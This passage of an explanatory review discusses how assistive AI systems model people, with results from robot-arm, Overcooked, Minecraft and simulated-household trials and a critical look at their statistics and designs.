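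Estimated depth in four-in-a-row rose with practice and with the time allowed. In an experiment that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, people traced the most rewarding path through a field of discs that scrolled down a screen. When the task got demanding, they preferred to look less far ahead or update their plans less often rather than plan less precisely. The chess players' pace depended on the type of game, even with the same time on the clock. The taxi drivers' initial thinking time had no relation to how quickly they then named streets, although both measures came from planning the same route, so someone could seem a slow planner on one measure but not the other.

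Stability within one familiar task is easier to find. For example, individual pedestrians repeatedly took one route out and a different route back. Bongiorno and colleagues note that they may have memorised both routes, so the pattern is little evidence of how they would plan a third.

The correlation between tasks determines how much an assistant should carry over. Suppose that someone plans two steps further ahead than average in one task, and that people vary equally in both tasks. The best linear prediction for the second task is the average plus the correlation times two:

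| Correlation between the tasks | Predicted depth above average | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 steps | 36% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 steps | 91% |
| 0 | 0 steps | 100% |

These correlations are invented, and the real correlation probably depends on how similar the tasks are. Unreliable estimates, like those of shifting depth in the simulated highway task, also lower it. Until someone measures the correlation for the tasks in question, an assistant should start close to the average and adjust its estimate based on what the person does in the new task.

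## Trials of assistants with real people

An assistant with a crude model of a person may still be useful, for instance if it only has to work out which of three cups they are reaching for. People may also find an assistant annoying even if its model of them is accurate. So researchers have to let people work with the assistant, measure how well they do, and ask what they thought of it.

### Steering a robot arm together

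In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to move a robot arm to a canteen, a block or a cup. Each person tried two kinds of assistance. One moved the arm towards all the likely goals at once. The other picked the most likely goal and helped only once the robot's hand was close to an object. Both inferred the goal with the same human model, a softmax planner with a very simple penalty for each moment, which stayed constant until the hand was near an object and then shrank as it got closer. The model also assumed that people ignored the robot's help.

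People grasped the objects faster and moved the joysticks less when the arm helped with every likely goal, and they noticed that they were faster. Yet when asked whether they would like to use each method, they rated the slower one higher, at 4.9 out of 7 on average compared with 4.1. With ten participants this difference was not statistically significant, but people felt significantly more in control with the slower method. One participant disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

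The joystick recordings help explain the disagreement. Some people who preferred the faster method let the arm move mostly on its own and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred the slower method often pushed against the arm's movements. The human model could not represent this resistance, so it treated every push as a sign of where the person wanted to go.

Javdani and colleagues then compared four methods on a harder task with 23 people, one of whom they left out of the analysis. Participants used a joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two kinds of movement at a time, so participants had to keep switching modes. The four methods were steering without help, the two kinds of help from the first trial, and a robot that chose a bite and went to it by itself.

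Helping with every likely goal led to significantly more successful attempts than no help or help with a single goal. The fully automatic robot was the fastest. Help with a single goal was no faster than no help, because it usually arrived too late. This time, people liked help with every likely goal significantly more than help with a single goal, but they did not rank it significantly above steering by themselves. On average, they also ranked steering by themselves above the automatic robot. One participant complained that the robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

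Javdani and colleagues suggest that preferences changed because the difficult part came at a different point in each task. People could easily bring the robot's hand near a cup, and single-goal help then turned the hand for the grasp. With the fork, the tedious part was turning it downwards at the start, before the robot could infer which bite the person wanted. This explanation came after the results, but it fits participants' comments.

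Even with the better method, the camera sometimes got the position of a bite slightly wrong, and the robot then kept moving the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it.

In the third trial, 28 people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them. The two could not work on the same box at once, so the robot had to predict which box the person would choose and pick another. The researchers compared three ways of doing this, and analysed the times of 26 participants:

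| Robot's method | Robot finished after | Whole job finished after |
|---|---|---|
| Stamp in a random order, ignoring the person | 46.4 s | 58.6 s |
| Predict the person's box, then commit to another | 56.7 s | 60.6 s |
| Keep predicting and adjusting | 64.6 s | 65.9 s |

The robot that kept adjusting never came within eight centimetres of the person's hand. People also waited less for it, an average of 0.46 seconds compared with 1.62 seconds for the robot that ignored them, but the job took seven seconds longer. People's ratings didn't depend on the method, although they were lower when the robot had come too close.

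These trials compared ways of using a prediction without changing the human model behind it, so the results don't show whether a softmax planner was a good choice.

### Practising with copies or with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) changed the human model in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it, and both get the same points. The assistant knows the goal from the start and has to anticipate how its partner will pursue it.

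Programs that play Go at a superhuman level learned by playing against copies of themselves. This works in a competitive game because an opponent's mistake can only help the program. In one of the paper's examples, a program would score 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it scores 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, a program that plans for a perfect partner would score 8 points with one, but it scores 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

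The researchers trained one kind of agent with copies of itself and a second kind in a population of agents that learned together. For a third kind, they recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and used behaviour cloning to train a neural network to predict a player's next action. They then trained an agent to score well alongside this network. The network is a forward model, but it has no explicit goals or planning.

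Sixty people each played with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Over all the kitchens, it scored significantly higher than each of them. The agents trained with copies made errors that a human partner would find strange. In one kitchen, such an agent had learned to use only one of two pots, and it waited there while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, such an agent kept colliding with people until they gave way.

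The advantage was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learn to work around an inflexible partner, which their simulated players could not do. They also suspect that results varied between kitchens because behaviour cloning produced a very poor human model in two of them and training went badly for one starting position in a third.

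Carroll and colleagues also tested a planning algorithm in simulation. It did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but it got stuck in loops when its model came from a different set of human games. A planner that relies on its human model can therefore do badly even when the model is roughly right.

Alternatively, the human model may have helped because it was erratic and so put the agent into more varied situations, whether or not it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that variety alone can help a great deal. They trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved each one at the beginning, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent to cook with all 96 versions. The early versions were clumsy, and the separately trained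 agents could settle on different habits, such as which side to pass on.

The 114 participants played 20 one-minute games with a range of partners, and after every second game they said which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with the agent trained on varied partners delivered the most soup, and people preferred that agent to all the others, including one trained with a human model. When the researchers left the clumsy, unfinished versions of partners out of the agent's training, its deliveries with a simulated person fell from 10.6 per game to 4.7, and its teams with real people also did significantly worse.

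Teams scored about equally well with the agent trained on a human model and with an agent from a population that had learned together, but people significantly preferred the agent trained on a human model.

This trial is weaker evidence against human models than it may seem. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people in each kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and used half of them for the human model. They also compared one imitation of a person with 96 varied partners, which doesn't separate the effect of realism from that of variety. They suggest combining the two.

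All 96 partners also had the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes what can happen when a person has a different one. A player who dislikes onions starts to make tomato soup, and an agent trained by this method makes the soup worthless by adding onions. Training with partners of different skill had not prepared the agent for a partner with a different goal. The paper proposes adding partners with various preferences to the training.

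Agents have since matched good human partners in at least some cases. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. They scored higher on average with one agent, trained to handle different conventions, than with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The goal was also fixed in *CooT* (2025), where each participant played with seven agents in each of three kitchens and was told to serve as many orders as possible.

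### Expecting people to repeat their mistakes

Behaviour cloning needs recordings of people doing the task. A softmax planner doesn't, but it treats every mistake as a fresh accident. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, looked for a model that needs no recordings and still expects people to be consistent. They assume that a person chooses a whole policy, with probability

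P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person who has a slightly bad policy keeps following it.

Suppose someone can walk to work by route A or a slightly shorter route B, and the softmax rule gives A a probability of 0.27. After four days on route A, the rule still gives 0.27 for the fifth. Now suppose 27% of people have a habit of taking A, the rest have a habit of taking B, and everyone follows their habit nine days out of ten. After one day on route A, the probability of taking it again is 0.72. After four days, it is 0.90. These numbers are invented and the model is much simpler than Laidlaw and Dragan's, but the reasoning is the same.

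In recordings of people playing Overcooked together, the softmax planner predicted their actions no better than random guessing in all three kitchens tested. The new model did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, although it learned only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

Laidlaw and Dragan then trained cooperative agents with each human model, but they tested these agents with a simulated partner instead of real people. Agents trained with the new model did better than those trained with the softmax planner and came close to those trained on human recordings. However, agents that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not. The model's main advantage in prediction, learning an individual's habits during the game, therefore did not visibly improve cooperation. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are harder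 to train.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

The assistant in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) had to infer its partner's goal, which the Overcooked agents had from the start. A person builds a house in an environment based on Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the design. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so no program could list them and compute a plan for each.

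The assistant uses a neural network to estimate how likely each type of block is to belong at each position in the building area, and to predict the person's next actions. A search algorithm uses both predictions to look ahead and choose the assistant's actions. This approach is practical because the assistant can dig out the foundations before it is clear what the roof will look like.

To train it, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight human models, including these three:

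| Human model | Prediction error (lower is better) | House complete after 5 minutes | House complete after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate softmax planner | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Behaviour cloning with search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The softmax planner built much faster than people do and predicted their actions very badly. Behaviour cloning predicted single actions best, but its small errors added up, and it fell behind real builders. The third model looks ahead for good moves while favouring those that people tend to make. It predicted actions nearly as well as behaviour cloning and built at a human pace, so the researchers trained their assistant with it. Of the human models in these trials, it is the most similar to the limited planners described earlier.

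Each participant in the trial built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the new assistant, with a rival assistant and with an expert human player. The rival had learned to predict builders' actions and then to imitate the expert's help. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the expert an average of 4.0, the new assistant 3.1 and the rival 1.7. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with the new assistant than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections, since after they removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

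This is good evidence that an assistant can help with a goal that isn't on a predefined list. It is weaker evidence about the human model, because the two assistants were trained by entirely different methods. The other assistant had also learned how to help from only nine recorded sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues did compare assistants trained with different human models, but they used simulated people. In that comparison, the models that combined imitation with search seemed to produce the best assistants.

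### Rewarding a language model for good explanations

AutoToM and thought-tracing call a language model many times for each question, which is too slow for an assistant helping someone in real time. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) moves most of this work into training. It teaches a small language model to name a person's likely goals in one step, without giving it the correct answers.

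During training, the language model reads a description or picture of what a person has done so far. It writes down several possible goals and a probability qᵢ for each. The reward for this answer is

R = Σᵢ qᵢ · [log P(actions | goalᵢ) + log P(goalᵢ)] − Σᵢ qᵢ · log qᵢ.

The first part favours goals that are plausible to begin with and would make the person's actions likely. The last part, the entropy, is larger when the probability is spread over several goals. The model writes 32 answers for each situation, and training makes the better ones more likely.

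To see why this teaches something like Bayes' rule, suppose that there are two possible goals. Multiplying each goal's prior by the probability of the actions gives 0.09 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so the correct posterior is 0.90 and 0.10. The rewards for three possible answers are:

| Answer | Reward | Reward without the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.00 | −2.41 | −2.41 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.63 |
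| 0.50 and 0.50 | −2.81 | −3.51 |

The correct posterior earns the highest reward. Without the entropy, the model would do best to put all its confidence in the favourite.

A forward model is still needed to supply P(actions | goal). In a grid world, this was an ordinary planner. In a simulated household, it was a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, which also judged how plausible each goal was. Without this judgment, a model could explain almost any action by inferring that the person wants every object in the house.

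The reward measures only how well the proposed goal explains the person's actions according to the forward model, not whether it matches their actual goal. If the forward model overestimates people's rationality, the small model will learn to do the same.

### From simulated people to twelve students

In the grid world, a simulated person wanted to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other, and a helper had to work out which two. Zhang and colleagues measured the speedup, which is the time the person needs alone divided by the time with help, minus one. A speedup of 25% means the task takes 20% less time with help.

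Two small versions of the open model Qwen3-VL produced speedups of 23.0% and 24.5% after MindZero training, up from 1.4% and −0.1% before it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-3-Flash produced no speedup, because their guesses kept changing and the helper kept turning around before it reached anything. However, the comparison was uneven, since only the trained models' instructions mentioned that the person always picks up the nearer of the two objects first.

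Training raised the smaller Qwen3-VL model's score on two-choice questions about the same grid world from 37.7% to 95.0%. Gemini-3-Pro, the best of the large models, scored 83.7%. In the household version, the best MindZero model scored 77.8%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning (73.5%) but slightly behind AutoToM running on Gemini-3-Flash (80.2%). MindZero's main advantage there is that it needs far less computation.

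The household assistance test used a simulated apartment. A simulated person set the table, prepared food, or loaded the fridge or dishwasher, and a helper tried to fetch the right things. The speedups were:

| Language model inferring the goal | Speedup before MindZero training | Speedup after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.3% | 4.3% |
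| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | – |

The large models answered without extended reasoning because the helper had to act in real time. AutoToM and thought-tracing were too slow to include. Training did not help Llama-3.2-3B much, apparently because the researchers first had to teach it the answer format using another model's mediocre outputs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. With Qwen3-4B, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 17.0% without the plausibility check, to 10.3% when the model named only one goal, and to 5.2% without the entropy. Considering several goals therefore mattered more than ruling out implausible ones, which fits the earlier argument that an assistant should act on the whole posterior.

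For the trial with real people, 12 students at Johns Hopkins University took over the role of the person in the simulated apartment. They clicked through four household tasks alone and with three versions of the helper. The averages for each task, in steps, were:

| Task | Alone | With untrained Qwen3-4B | With MindZero | With Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| 5 | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
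| 8 | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| 13 | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |

The average speedup was 2.6% with the untrained model, 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash. MindZero sped people up in all four tasks, while the untrained model slowed them down in two. MindZero's average speedup was almost the same as with simulated people, which is encouraging because methods often do worse with real people than with simulated ones.

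Zhang and colleagues report no significant difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash (p = 0.24), but this doesn't show that the two are equally good. The test seems to have compared only one pair of averages for each of the four tasks, since a one-sided test on those averages gives the same p-value and the published standard errors match the variation between them. A 95% interval calculated this way runs from MindZero being 11 points better to 19 points worse. If other tasks varied as much as these, reliably detecting a true difference of 3.7 points would take about 50 tasks.

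The same calculation puts MindZero's own speedup between about zero and 40%. Adding more students would not narrow this range much, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks people do. The study also reports only the number of steps, so it doesn't show whether people liked the helper or felt it got in their way.

The simulated apartment made the inference easier than it would be in a real home. MindZero's instructions listed five possible kinds of task, the objects that could be involved and where those objects could go. The researchers say they tested the helper in different apartments from those used in training, but their list shows that one of the two test apartments was also used in training.

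### What differed between the assistants

To measure how much a human model contributes, researchers would have to give people two assistants that differ only in that model. Most of these trials changed something else:

| Trial | What differed between the assistants | Who chose the person's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping objects | How the robot used its prediction | Researchers |
| Picking up food | How the robot used its prediction, if it made one | Participants, from three bites |
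| Wrapping gifts | How the robot used its prediction, if it made one | Participants chose the order of the boxes |
| Overcooked (Carroll and colleagues) | Partners in training | Researchers |
| Overcooked (Strouse and colleagues) | Partners in training | Researchers |
| Minecraft | Whole method of training | Researchers |
| Simulated household | Language model that inferred the goal | Researchers |

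None of the seven trials had people work with both an assistant that assumed a softmax planner and one that assumed a planner with a limited budget, memory or attention. The two Overcooked trials come closest, but they compared an imitation of human play with other artificial partners. Assistants designed around such planning limits, such as the one that reminded forgetful walkers what they had seen, have been tried mainly on simulated users.

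Assigned goals make the results easy to score, but they also remove some of the mistakes that such an assistant could help with. The household trial showed participants their task, their progress and a list of every visible object on the screen. The woman in the kitchen had none of these, and she forgot about a mug on the table that such a list would have included.
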